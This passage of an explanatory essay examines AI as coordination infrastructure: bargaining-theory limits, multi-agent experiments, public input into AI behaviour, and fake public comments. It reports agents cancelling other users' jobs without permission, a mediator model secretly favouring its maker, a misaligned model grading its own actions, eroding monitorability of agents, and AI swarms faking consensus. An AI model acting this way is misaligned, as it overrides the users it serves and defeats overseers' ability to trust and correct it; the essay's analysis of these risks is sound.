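| Both numbers are known | Whenever *b* is greater than *s* | 100% |
| Best voluntary, self-financing procedure | Gap of at least 1/4 | 84% |
| Fixed price of £5,000 | Both sides accept the price | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | Gap of at least 1/2 | 50%, including the broker's profit |

A cleverer mediator could not recover the missing 16 per cent. A mediator could reproduce the results of any bargaining process, however many rounds or however much AI it involves, by asking both sides for their numbers, working out how each would have bargained, and imposing the outcome. Neither side would gain by lying to this mediator, because if a lie helped, that side would already have bargained as if it were true in the original process. So if no mediator who makes honesty worthwhile can achieve every good trade, no other process can either.

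The warehouse can always pretend that the minibus is worth slightly less to it. To keep the warehouse honest, its expected profit has to rise with *b* at a rate equal to its chance of getting the minibus. If every good trade happens, that chance is *b*, so the expected profit must be at least *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of *b*. The same reasoning gives the hospital another 1/6. The two sides therefore need a total expected profit of at least 1/3 to be honest, but their trades create only 1/6.

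This calculation doesn't depend on how intelligent the mediator is. Forethought accepts that lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit the liar, and hopes to make it rare, unprofitable or hard to do well. More capable delegates might make lying easier to do well, since they could be better at spotting when a lie would help.

With two parties, about 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail under the best procedure, but they are the ones with the least to gain. The loss can be larger for other patterns of values, though *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gain when the two parties' values are independent. Many real deals fail for more ordinary reasons, such as the warehouse never finding out that the hospital has a minibus, and AI could prevent those failures without contradicting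 the theorem.

### What a subsidy or an audit changes

An outsider can subsidise the bargaining so that both sides have a reason to be honest. In the minibus example, the council would have to contribute 1/6 on average, or £1,667 for each pair that bargains, which is as much as the average gain from trade. The hospital and the warehouse receive the money, so it isn't wasted, but taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay so much to help two employers agree on a minibus.

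If an AI auditor can verify from the hospital's records exactly what giving up the minibus would cost, the mediator can set the price at that cost. The warehouse then buys whenever the minibus is worth more to it than that, so no good trade fails. But the hospital makes no profit at that price, so it has little reason to show the auditor its records unless the two sides agree in advance to share the gain some other way.

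The sides can also make the price depend on facts that will come out later. The warehouse could pay a small sum now and a fee for each worker the minibus carries, a number the hospital can check. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020) study such deals in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*. In their model, private information becomes verifiable by the time the parties carry out the agreement, and they find equilibria in which the parties always agree.

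An audit works for costs that leave records. It is much less useful for the noise from the bus depot, because no document shows how much a household minds being woken at four in the morning.

### A hundred homeowners

Bargaining for a whole population is also much harder than bargaining between two parties. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a group that can go ahead with a project only if every member agrees. Each member's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. They proved, under mild conditions, that the chance of the group approving a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows.

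In Krier's example of this type, a developer has to find a price that every homeowner in a neighbourhood will accept. Suppose there are 100 homeowners and each would lose between nothing and £10,000 from the building, with every amount equally likely. Their total loss will be about £500,000. The building is worth £800,000 to the developer, so the project should go ahead. But if the developer offers everyone £8,000, the chance that all 100 accept is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. To be certain that everyone accepts, the developer would have to offer each homeowner £10,000, which would cost £1 million, more than the building is worth.

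Asking people what they would lose doesn't help much, because each person's answer is one of a hundred and hardly affects whether the project goes ahead. Everyone can therefore claim close to £10,000 at little risk.

Krier proposes a bargaining club. Homeowners privately enter the least they would accept, and software turns these amounts into one offer that pays everyone the same price, so that exaggerating won't raise anyone's payment. This doesn't work if everyone has to agree, because the price must then satisfy whoever asks for the most. Even if all 100 homeowners are honest, the highest amount will average about £9,900, and paying everyone that price would cost about £990,000.

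Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, and making anyone who blocks a project pay for what others lose. Those rules could discourage absurd demands, but some homeowners could end up worse off than if the developer had never come. More housing may justify that, and ordinary planning decisions make people worse off too. But the bargain is then no longer voluntary for everyone, so the rules need the same political justification as a tax.

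The theorem is weaker when people's losses are related. If new research shows that diesel fumes are more harmful than people thought, most households near a depot will become more worried, and a mediator who sees all the claims can judge whether one is plausible by comparing it with the others. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that large groups can then reach the efficient decision if the mediator's budget can absorb some losses. However, in the profit-maximising version of the scheme, people harmed by the pollution are compensated only if everybody reports harm. It would be hard to explain to a household with an asthmatic child that it will receive nothing because a neighbour reported no harm.

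### One agent each or one for everybody

The theory assumes that both sides bargain competently. Experiments with AI agents suggest that they often fail well before reaching the theoretical limit.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that served different users but shared a resource. In one setting, researchers' agents had to divide a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, agents shared a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group booking or food order. The study compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

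| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, against the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Software release queue | Value of merged changes, against the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

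In the group orders and bookings, one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The single agent honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some of the causes are also common in human committees. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. But teams usually achieved more in the runs where this happened, so a measure of total value would reward behaviour that most users would resent.

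Teams sometimes failed even though one of their agents had the necessary information. In the harder clinic tests, at least one agent had all the facts about the urgent case for 80 per cent of the patients Opus 5's teams failed. In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often after it had started to commit. When failed cases were rerun with software that blocked checkout until that agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block.

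Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value also let teams of four and eight outperform the single agent on the computing budget. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent, but the single agent did not receive those instructions, which makes the comparison less fair. Paliskara and colleagues point out that different settings needed different fixes, and that nobody may be able to appoint a lead when strangers' agents meet.

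These results count against simply giving everyone a delegate, but they don't show that a single agent is the right choice for a dispute. The users in these tests had no reason to lie and nothing to lose by telling one agent everything. A hospital and a warehouse would be more careful about what they told a shared agent, and would want to know who controlled it. People may also prefer to have their own representative, as participants did in the earlier experiment on dividing an AI safety budget.

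Agents can also fail to coordinate because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how they spread their requests. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when every agent saw the same arbitrary number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The numbers contained no useful information, but different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently. If most of a town's delegates ran on the same model, they might all send their users to the same quiet road and congest it.

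### Cartels and plots

Suppose three bus companies are bidding for the town's contracts and want to agree to bid high. They face much the same problems as the two districts. Each company would gain by secretly undercutting the others, none wants to reveal its costs, and they can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. Delegates could work out how to share the contracts, a confidential auditor could confirm that nobody had cheated, and any company that cheated could forfeit a deposit held in escrow. Conspirators in a coup have a similar problem, because each needs to know that the others will act and won't inform on them.

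Forethought names price-setting, crime rings and coup plots as possible uses of these tools, and considers confidential tools especially risky. Such uses are hard to prevent by restricting a technique, because legitimate groups need the same techniques. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and, like a union, quote a factory one non-negotiable price for accepting its pollution. Three bus companies could use the same technique to fix the price they quote the council.

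Lower transaction costs might still favour the public, since organising is much harder for 10,000 residents than for a small group with a clear shared interest. But companies will probably get good tools sooner. Forethought expects that, by default, expensive systems could help wealthy users most, while coordination across whole societies improves more slowly.

Forethought nevertheless wants to speed up some of this work, partly because it thinks society may need better coordination to manage advanced AI and partly because it expects someone to build the tools anyway. The second reason is a better argument for studying the dangers early than for building the tools sooner, and Forethought is unsure whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It is more confident about open facilitation and about widely available software that shows how people could abuse a proposed set of rules.

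Privacy makes the problem harder. If outsiders can read what everyone's agents are negotiating for, governments and companies can use the information for surveillance, but if nobody can, criminals can find each other safely. One compromise is to disclose agreements but keep the underlying data secret. A council could require bidders to declare any agreement between their agents, including the parties and what an auditor is checking, and let the competition authority inspect the rest. Companies that are already breaking the law won't declare anything, so the authority would also need the power to demand records from whoever runs the mediator.

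## The argument for AI as coordination infrastructure

Forethought's hope that better coordination would help society to manage advanced AI is part of a wider argument. Researchers put it in different ways, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Many of the gravest harms, including a race to build dangerous AI, happen because groups fail to act on what most of their members want.
2. A main cause of that failure is the cost of hearing, understanding and bargaining with other people.
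3. AI can lower that cost without corrupting the result.
4. Cheaper coordination helps beneficial projects more than harmful ones.
5. Institutions can adopt the new systems in time to matter.

The weak conclusion is that effort should go into coordination as well as supervising AI, and the strong one is that coordination should come first.

### Who holds which version

The AI Objectives Institute, the non-profit behind Talk to the City, holds the weak version of the argument. It regards a failure to address existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) as a failure of social coordination, and it made scalable coordination one of its three lines of research. It leaves most technical work on aligning AI to others but calls progress on that work essential.

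Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, start with institutions, because the most powerful systems today are governments, firms and NGOs. They use "alignment system" for anything that chooses the action whose likely results best match what people want. Suppose *P*(*x*|*a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *x*, and *φ*(*x*, *W*) measures, from −1 to 1, how well that outcome fits the public's will, *W*. In a simplified form, the system chooses the action with the highest total of

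Σ *P*(*x*|*a*) × *φ*(*x*, *W*)

Say the council thinks an earlier bus has a 70 per cent chance of getting the night staff to work, which residents rate at 0.8, and a 30 per cent chance of running almost empty, which they rate at −0.4. The earlier bus scores 0.56 − 0.12 = 0.44, and the council compares that with the score of every other option. Konya and colleagues think most powerful institutions already decide in roughly this way, except that some other goal stands where *W* should be. They want to put the public's will there, and to do the same for the most powerful AI systems. That makes theirs a weak version too, with one method serving both purposes. (They take no position on how to combine 10,000 people's wishes into a single *W*, which is much of the difficulty.)

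Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, comes closest to the strong version. Almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, they will have handled collective action, institutions or knowledge badly somewhere along the way. Douglas thinks a society competent enough at these things could largely eliminate the existential risks it creates for itself, and therefore argues that greatly improving collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy, "potentially as an even higher priority than technical alignment". In the best case, people could put off solving the alignment problem for as long as they needed. Douglas hedges this a good deal, and in the comments calls the approach very hard and probably complementary to alignment work.

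Tang's position fits neither version neatly, because it concerns who should do the aligning. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, Tang objects that a few people in a few companies choose the training data, set the objectives and decide what counts as good behaviour for systems that billions use. Social media companies tried central control in the 2010s, and Facebook's systems failed to stem the military's disinformation against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang prefers Community Notes, where users with different views decide which corrections appear. Elsewhere Tang speaks of "reverse alignment", which means changing institutions and society instead of only taming AI.

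*The 6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) makes this more practical. It describes six practices: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Tang and Green borrow from care ethics because it assumes that one side is much more powerful than the other. A carer often is, and so may be a chatbot that writes thousands of times faster than a person. Under their scheme, a representative group agrees on what an AI system should and shouldn't do in their community. The supplier then publishes a pledge that covers the parts it can deliver, with deadlines, remedies and preferably independent oversight. Caroline Green, who researches social care at Oxford, reports that technology companies in British social care are already signing such a pledge, which people who give and receive care helped shape.

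### From a tool to infrastructure

Software that a council hires for one consultation is a tool, whereas infrastructure is more like the road network, which many people use for purposes its builders didn't foresee and which somebody has to maintain.

| | Tool | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One council runs one consultation | Councils, unions and residents' groups share a system |
| Duration | It ends when the report comes out | Residents can return to it and correct what they said |
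| Standards | The supplier's own format | Published formats, so that users can change supplier |
| Duty | The council may drop it whenever it likes | Somebody must keep it open to everyone and answer what people say |

Tang wants to move "from pilots to infrastructure that billions can rely on", and emphasizes open standards most. Utah's Digital Choice Act, for instance, requires social media platforms to let users take their networks of contacts elsewhere. If residents and councils could move their consultation records in the same way, they could leave a supplier that treated them badly. Konya and colleagues call for a record of the public's will that nearly everyone trusts, outsiders can verify and anyone can use for free.

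They also have a technical reason for sharing one system. If *N* people each write one statement, there are *N*² possible votes. If each person has time for 50, a thousand people can cast 5 per cent of the possible votes, but 10,000 people can cast only 0.5 per cent. A model can predict the missing votes from the ones people did cast, and Konya and colleagues cite early work suggesting that a constant number of votes per person may be enough however large the group. But the method needs everyone's votes in one place, which is a drawback if that place is badly run. A town would find a shared system harder to abandon than a tool it used for one consultation, because its bus timetable, its planning decisions and its deal with the next district would all depend on it.

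### What most people want

AI looks like a good example of an issue on which the American majority is not getting its way. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found more negative than positive views of AI in all five surveys it compared. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

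These figures don't show that a majority wants anyone to stop. Someone can worry about AI and still want the cancer drug it might help discover, and people who answer "too fast" haven't said how much slower they would like it to go or what they would give up. Douglas concedes that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from AI if faster medical research might save them or their families. Even perfect communication wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about values.

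A race between developers supports the premise better, because it can happen even if every developer would rather slow down. Suppose two companies each value the possible results as follows: 3 if both go slowly, 1 if both race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for going slowly alone. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by both going slowly.

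Not every grave harm works like this. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay on how humanity might keep control of its future, describes "unilateral imposition", in which an AI or a small human group gains the power to shape the future regardless of what everyone else wants. Good coordination among everyone else might prevent the takeover, but the takeover itself isn't a group failing to do what it wants. People can also agree on a mistake. One reader of Douglas's post pointed out that if some advance in AI were catastrophic by default, what would matter is understanding this in time. If nobody in a group understood the danger, the group could coordinate perfectly and still go ahead. Douglas agreed that the post passed over a lot here. The premise is limited to "many" of the gravest harms, and with that limit it seems right.

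### Opposed interests and unequal power

Difficulty communicating may not explain these failures. Each of the two racing companies may know exactly what the other wants. If so, hearing each other more clearly wouldn't help them, but an easy way to check whether the other had slowed down might. The premise therefore has to include bargaining as well as listening.

Unequal power is a harder problem. Konya and colleagues note that only around 20 per cent of Americans approved of Congress over the decade before they wrote, and see this as a sign that democracies increasingly fail to do what citizens want. But low approval is just as likely when legislators know what people want but have other priorities as when they don't know. One way to tell the difference is to make listening easier and see whether decisions change. In the US consultation on the AI action plan, thousands of people complained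 about copyright, but the plan did not address it.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that giving the public more say over an institution takes power from other people in it, who are often self-interested. They expect overcoming these people's resistance to be among the hardest parts of the work. Where an institution isn't trying to serve the public at all, they say the main challenge is to "hijack" its decision-making and replace its goal, which probably requires support from the powerful insiders who have the most to lose.

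To show what their system might look like without this obstacle, Konya and colleagues imagine designing a government from scratch for a colony on Mars. Citizens make most of the important decisions directly, while an executive handles urgent ones using constantly updated data on public opinion. Citizens can also remove the executive. That power seems to matter most, because it gives the executive a reason to read data it might otherwise prefer not to see.

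Defenders of the argument can reply that making it easier to organise can also give people power. Large groups are often weak because they are hard to organise, and 10,000 residents who can agree on one price for a factory's pollution have a power they didn't have before. Douglas suspects that the best version might have to give people some direct influence as well as help with reasoning, but is unsure how important this is. The reply works where a group already has something to withhold, such as consent, votes or labour. Children and people in other countries have little to withhold from a town council, however easy bargaining becomes.

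People fail to coordinate partly because it takes too much effort. This explanation is strongest where their interests already fit together and nobody powerful is opposed, as with night workers who could share a minibus if they knew about each other.

### Lower cost without a corrupted result

AI has clearly made it easier to collect and sort what people say. Whether the result still reflects their views depends on the system. In the experiments described in earlier sections, group statements gave minorities more weight after critiques, but summaries represented unusual opinions less well, and an AI facilitator shifted charity money without making anyone less satisfied.

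Konya and colleagues suggest ways to check systems that predict votes. The operator can hide some real votes from the model and compare its predictions with them, show people the votes predicted for them, and publish the raw data so that anyone can redo the count. These are good checks, and a council could demand them now. They work because a predicted vote is either right or wrong. A summary of 1,000 comments can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the school route, so the premise has less support for summaries.

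### The internet precedent

The internet is an awkward precedent for the claim that easier coordination will mostly do good. One reader of Douglas's post imagines hearing in 1980 about both the internet and the language models of 2025, and thinks the internet would have seemed far more helpful for coordination and sensible decisions. In practice, the reader writes, it "was not great at this". The reader expects AI to make things both better and worse, and expects campaigners for good uses to have about as much influence as internet activists had.

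Another reader, who went online in the early 1990s, remembers the internet as a surprisingly cooperative place where reputation mattered. In this account, it declined later, after Facebook started to optimise for engagement and found that rage increased it. If that is right, the internet could support coordination well, but the companies that ran it came to earn their money from something else. An AI mediator whose owner sells advertising might decline for the same reason.

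Douglas agrees that today's models will by default do both good and harm, but sees some differences from the internet. The head of an AI company is more likely than the head of a social media company to worry about causing a disaster. Power over AI is also concentrated, so AI may be easier to steer. Much of the benefit would come from helping a fairly small number of powerful people understand events and work together. However, the same concentration would also make it easier to steer AI companies away from the public interest.

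Forethought is less certain about how AI will affect people's reasoning. AI could help people find out what is true, make the world harder to understand without anyone intending it, or give malicious people new ways to confuse others. Forethought argues that feedback loops could then greatly amplify either improvement or decline. A society that reasons well is better at choosing tools that help it reason, and one that reasons badly is presumably worse at choosing them.

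Another of Douglas's readers grants that the tools work but asks why they wouldn't produce a few factions that are each peaceful and well organised internally but "at each other's throats". Each would be something of an echo chamber, and almost all would be wrong about something crucial. Douglas didn't answer this second objection, which is probably the better one. Suppose the east and west of the town each get their own excellent mediator. Three eastern councillors previously had doubts about the hospital route and might have voted with the west. Once the districts have talked through their internal differences, each arrives with ten votes and a single demand of its own. The town becomes harder to govern because each district has become better at coordinating.

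Systems can be built to work between groups, as with Polis, which scores agreement across opinion groups. But factions choose their own tools, and their leaders will often prefer a system that helps the faction win to one that helps it compromise. A large membership also doesn't make a cause good. Ten thousand residents can organise as easily to keep a homeless hostel out of their neighbourhood as to clean up a factory.

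The AI Objectives Institute has a strategy it calls differential technological development, which means building protective technology before the technology it protects against. One attraction is that it doesn't require perfect forecasts of AI's effects. But developers do need to know which technology is protective, and a tool that helps many parties agree on one price will help both residents and price-fixing bus companies. The premise that coordination favours good projects is therefore better read as a goal for designers and funders than as a prediction. It could come true if they choose carefully, but the technology doesn't guarantee it.

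### Fast AI and slow institutions

Douglas accepts that the plan fails if AI progress becomes extremely fast. Short of that, the case for optimism is that society gets far less from existing models than it could. Uses that require almost everybody to have an AI could perhaps run on models from 2025. Uses that may need much stronger models, such as coordination between countries or oversight of AI laboratories, involve relatively few people, so the systems wouldn't have to spread far. Douglas also hopes for a tipping point, after which a better-coordinated society would rightly put more effort into coordination.

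A commenter on *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* objects that Krier's writing seems to imply that people must wait for human-level AI to improve collective reasoning. The commenter thinks many of the building blocks already exist, and that giving each person an agent is only a small part of what one could do with them.

Both replies address whether the technology will be ready, but its readiness was probably never the slowest part of the process. In Bowling Green, software organised residents' ideas in minutes, but the plan they contributed to is due about two years after the vote. Taiwan looks much faster. Tang reports that legal drafts came out two months after the March 2024 assembly, the legislature passed them unanimously in July, and the scam advertisements had disappeared by 2025. But there is no clear link between the assembly and the law, so this is mainly evidence that a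 government can move fast when it wants to.

The timing of adoption also looks worst in the areas most important to the argument. Douglas names international coordination and democratic oversight as areas where adoption could be very difficult. A race to build dangerous AI can cross borders, and using AI to plan a town's buses does nothing to slow it. A defender could plausibly say that towns are where people learn to trust such systems, but starting there makes the route to an international agreement longer.

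### A mediator that somebody has to supervise

The strong conclusion has a problem that the weak one doesn't. An AI mediator is itself an AI system, so someone has to make sure it represents people faithfully. Suppose two AI companies use a model to negotiate a slowdown, and the model subtly favours the company that built it. The other company would be right to refuse the deal, even if it only suspected the bias. Coordination through AI can't come entirely before supervision, because it depends on supervision having worked.

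Supervision isn't getting easier, either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models before release. The paper calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor is now commonly a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026 the institute described how the foundations of this oversight were likely to erode. By December, many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

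The simplest reply is that useful coordination systems needn't be advanced. Community Notes and the voting part of Polis run on published formulas, and one of Douglas's readers considers Community Notes probably the most successful recent example of the category. Residents can also check an AI's summary of their own comments about buses. This is a good reply for modest uses, but the strong conclusion requires systems that could help rival companies or countries agree on something they badly want to cheat on.

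Konya and colleagues hope instead that the two problems can be solved together, which they call "symbiotic improvement". The AI system that people are trying to align would also predict the effects of its own possible actions, compare them with the public's will, and fill in gaps in the data about what the public wants. As the model became more capable, it would get better at these tasks, so oversight would improve too. Konya and colleagues know of no system that does this, and they describe the link between capability and oversight as a conjecture that needs experiments. The danger is that a model with the wrong aims would be evaluating its own actions, and greater capability would also make it better at producing favorable evaluations.

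A third reply is that supervision also depends on coordination, because a company that spends months testing a model may lose ground to one that doesn't. Even a perfect method of monitoring AI would achieve little if competing companies agreed to use it only when it was convenient. This seems right, and it is the best reason to reject the view that either must come first. It supports the weak conclusion that both are worth working on.

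Tang's approach has the same problem. Even if the public decides what the AI should do by drawing a red line, somebody still has to check that the AI does it.

Douglas also recognises that making society behave well could be as hard as aligning AI. People aren't very good at correcting institutions, overseeing them or stopping parts of them from pursuing their own aims. A reader replied that institutions still behave better than one would expect of an AI with the same powers. Legislators can give the US Federal Reserve a goal such as stable prices and maximum employment, and it will basically pursue that goal within legal and ethical limits. If someone built an equally well-behaved AI that could replace the Federal Reserve, the reader suggests, people would say that the alignment problem had been solved. This gives some support to beginning with institutions, although the Federal Reserve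 has operated under laws and elected governments for a century.

If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, all five together have a chance of about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the work would still have some value in the other 67 per cent of cases because a premise can be partly true. A one in three chance is more than enough to support the weak conclusion, since the stakes are high and better consultations are worth having anyway. The strong conclusion requires a reason to think that the next researcher would do more good on coordination than on supervision. None of these writers provides that comparison, and Douglas more modestly proposes a serious effort to work out what a sufficiently capable society would look like and whether anyone could build it.

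### Public input into how AI behaves

Coordination systems can also help with supervision directly, by giving developers a better idea of what the public wants from AI. Konya and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that small groups of experts were choosing the principles for AI models, while ordinary people mostly gave feedback by rating individual answers. They proposed letting the public choose the principles, and asking people which outcomes they want instead of which answers they like.

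Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried the first of these ideas in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose principles and vote on them. The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a public constitution, trained a model on it, and compared it with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic's staff. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas.

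In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in nine social categories, such as disability and age, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. This shows that a company can train a working model on rules the public chose. It is weaker evidence that the public's rules were better, because the study compared only two models and the researchers had to merge and reword people's statements before training. The exercise also led Anthropic to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Tang notes that OpenAI has also run such "alignment assemblies" with the Collective Intelligence Project.

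Global Dialogues uses public input to evaluate models rather than train them. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, describes six rounds with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Organisers select people to fill quotas for different groups, use AI to help with facilitation and translation, and look for agreement across groups as well as minority concerns. People in many countries worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted AI systems to explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them.

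The organisation turns such priorities into tests on a platform called Weval. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI politically biased. They produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with more than 70 per cent agreement across the political groups. Seeking cross-group agreement is sensible here, because a definition of bias that only one side accepts is useless. In another project, before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, most models tested on practical questions gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied local context.

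The organisation reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from the dialogues to test assumptions and plan evaluations. It also reports that Weval's results influenced how companies tuned and released models. It doesn't name a model that was tuned or released differently as a result, and the influence is hard to judge until it or a company does.

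The data also need care if they are to serve as "ground truth" for testing whether AI systems represent communities accurately, as Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, wants. Agnew reports that 37 per cent of people thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives, while the annual review puts the figure at 58 per cent for local elected representatives. The gap may be due to the different wording, or the figures may come from different rounds, but a developer who tested a model against one would get a very different result with the other. Some of the questions Agnew reports had just over 1,000 respondents, or about 15 per country if spread evenly across 70 countries. A random sample of 15 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so these rounds can describe broad regions at best.

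Public input won't necessarily make AI safer. In the same dialogues, 28 per cent of participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. They were a minority, but people who want humans to stay in charge of AI can't assume that every public will agree with them.

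## Manipulation, bias and control of the system

Suppose a property developer wants the town's new bus to run past an estate it is building, and an honest council asks the public about the route. The developer could send in thousands of comments from invented residents. If the AI that sorts the comments is already biased towards new building, the developer may not need to do anything. It could also buy the company that supplies the AI.

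Each threat needs its own defence. Checking who sent the comments won't correct a biased summary, and an unbiased model is little help if its owner can change the report.

### Comments nobody wrote

Fake public comments predate chatbots. In 2017 the US communications regulator was preparing to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes how telecoms companies hired public relations firms, which flooded the regulator with comments in the names of invented and dead people. New York's attorney general later fined some of the firms involved.

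In a more recent case, the board of a southern California air regulator voted 7–5 in June 2025 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 emails against the fees came through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy campaigns. The regulator usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item. Its staff wrote to a small sample of the senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their message and three said they knew nothing about it.

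The figure of three out of five comes from a tiny sample. Even if the sample were random, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing individual letters in place of identical ones, and the consultant behind the campaign says it made it easy for real people to voice their concerns. Agency insiders think the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action over any such penalties, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. According to CleanTechnica (2026), campaigners have asked state and local prosecutors to investigate, and CiviClick faces similar allegations in North Carolina.

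The UK government received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping, and the health department classed 90,835 of them as the work of bots. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that removing these responses reversed the apparent majority on disposable vapes. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 81.3 per cent of respondents opposed restrictions when the bots were included, but 79.6 per cent were in favour once they were removed. The department disregarded the bot responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

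These bots were crude, though. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how the industry argued against the law, notes that all but two of the bots answered only three of the consultation's 71 questions, and that none wrote any text. The department noticed that fraudulent responses often came in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but the study doesn't say that AI produced the responses. A language model could have answered all 71 questions as a different person each time, which would have been much harder to catch.

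The department hasn't disclosed its exact methods, and it refused to release the technical data behind the responses, so the researchers couldn't check its classification. Secrecy makes sense if future attackers could use the published methods to avoid detection. But a government that can discard three quarters of the responses by a secret method has a lot of power over the result, even if it seems to have used that power well here.

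Until September 2026, a person could inflate the comment count on the US government's comment website without using a bot. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the site had published about 165,000.

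The easiest defence is to ignore the number of comments. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) point out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider that number and instead emphasises the substance of distinct arguments. On that principle, 20,000 identical warnings about the school route carry no more weight than one.

This works better for civil servants than for elected board members, who reasonably want to know what their voters think. A flood of comments also does harm even when nobody tallies them. Staff can't set aside 20,000 comments as duplicates if they make slightly different points. An AI tool could read them all, but it would report the invented concerns alongside the real ones.

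### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes what a more capable attacker might do. The paper appeared in *Science*, and Audrey Tang is one of its 22 authors. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to how people respond, work across platforms and need little human supervision.

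The variety defeats older detectors, which flag accounts that behave suspiciously alike. In the bus consultation, one agent might pose as a pensioner who complains about cold shelters in March and comes to support the developer's route in May. Another might pose as a student who argues with the pensioner, so neither looks like part of a campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", in which a swarm of AI agents plants the same idea in communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support across the divide. Twenty people who reach a view separately are better evidence for it than one person who repeats it twenty times, but a swarm makes repetition from a single source look like agreement among independent people.

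Most of this is a forecast, and the paper presents the harms as conditional. Its main example from before generative AI, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, is fairly reassuring because 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited that operation and that AI removes the limit. A consultation is probably an easier target than a national election, because a few thousand fake participants can outnumber the real ones.

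Better detection would still mistake some genuine contributions for manipulation. Parents who have just heard about a new school route will all write in the same week, perhaps copying phrases from the same leaflet. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine campaigns also come in bursts, and that people could falsely accuse opponents of being bots to discredit them. AI-written text isn't proof of fraud either, since a night-shift nurse may have asked a chatbot to help with her English.

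### Sixty fake members

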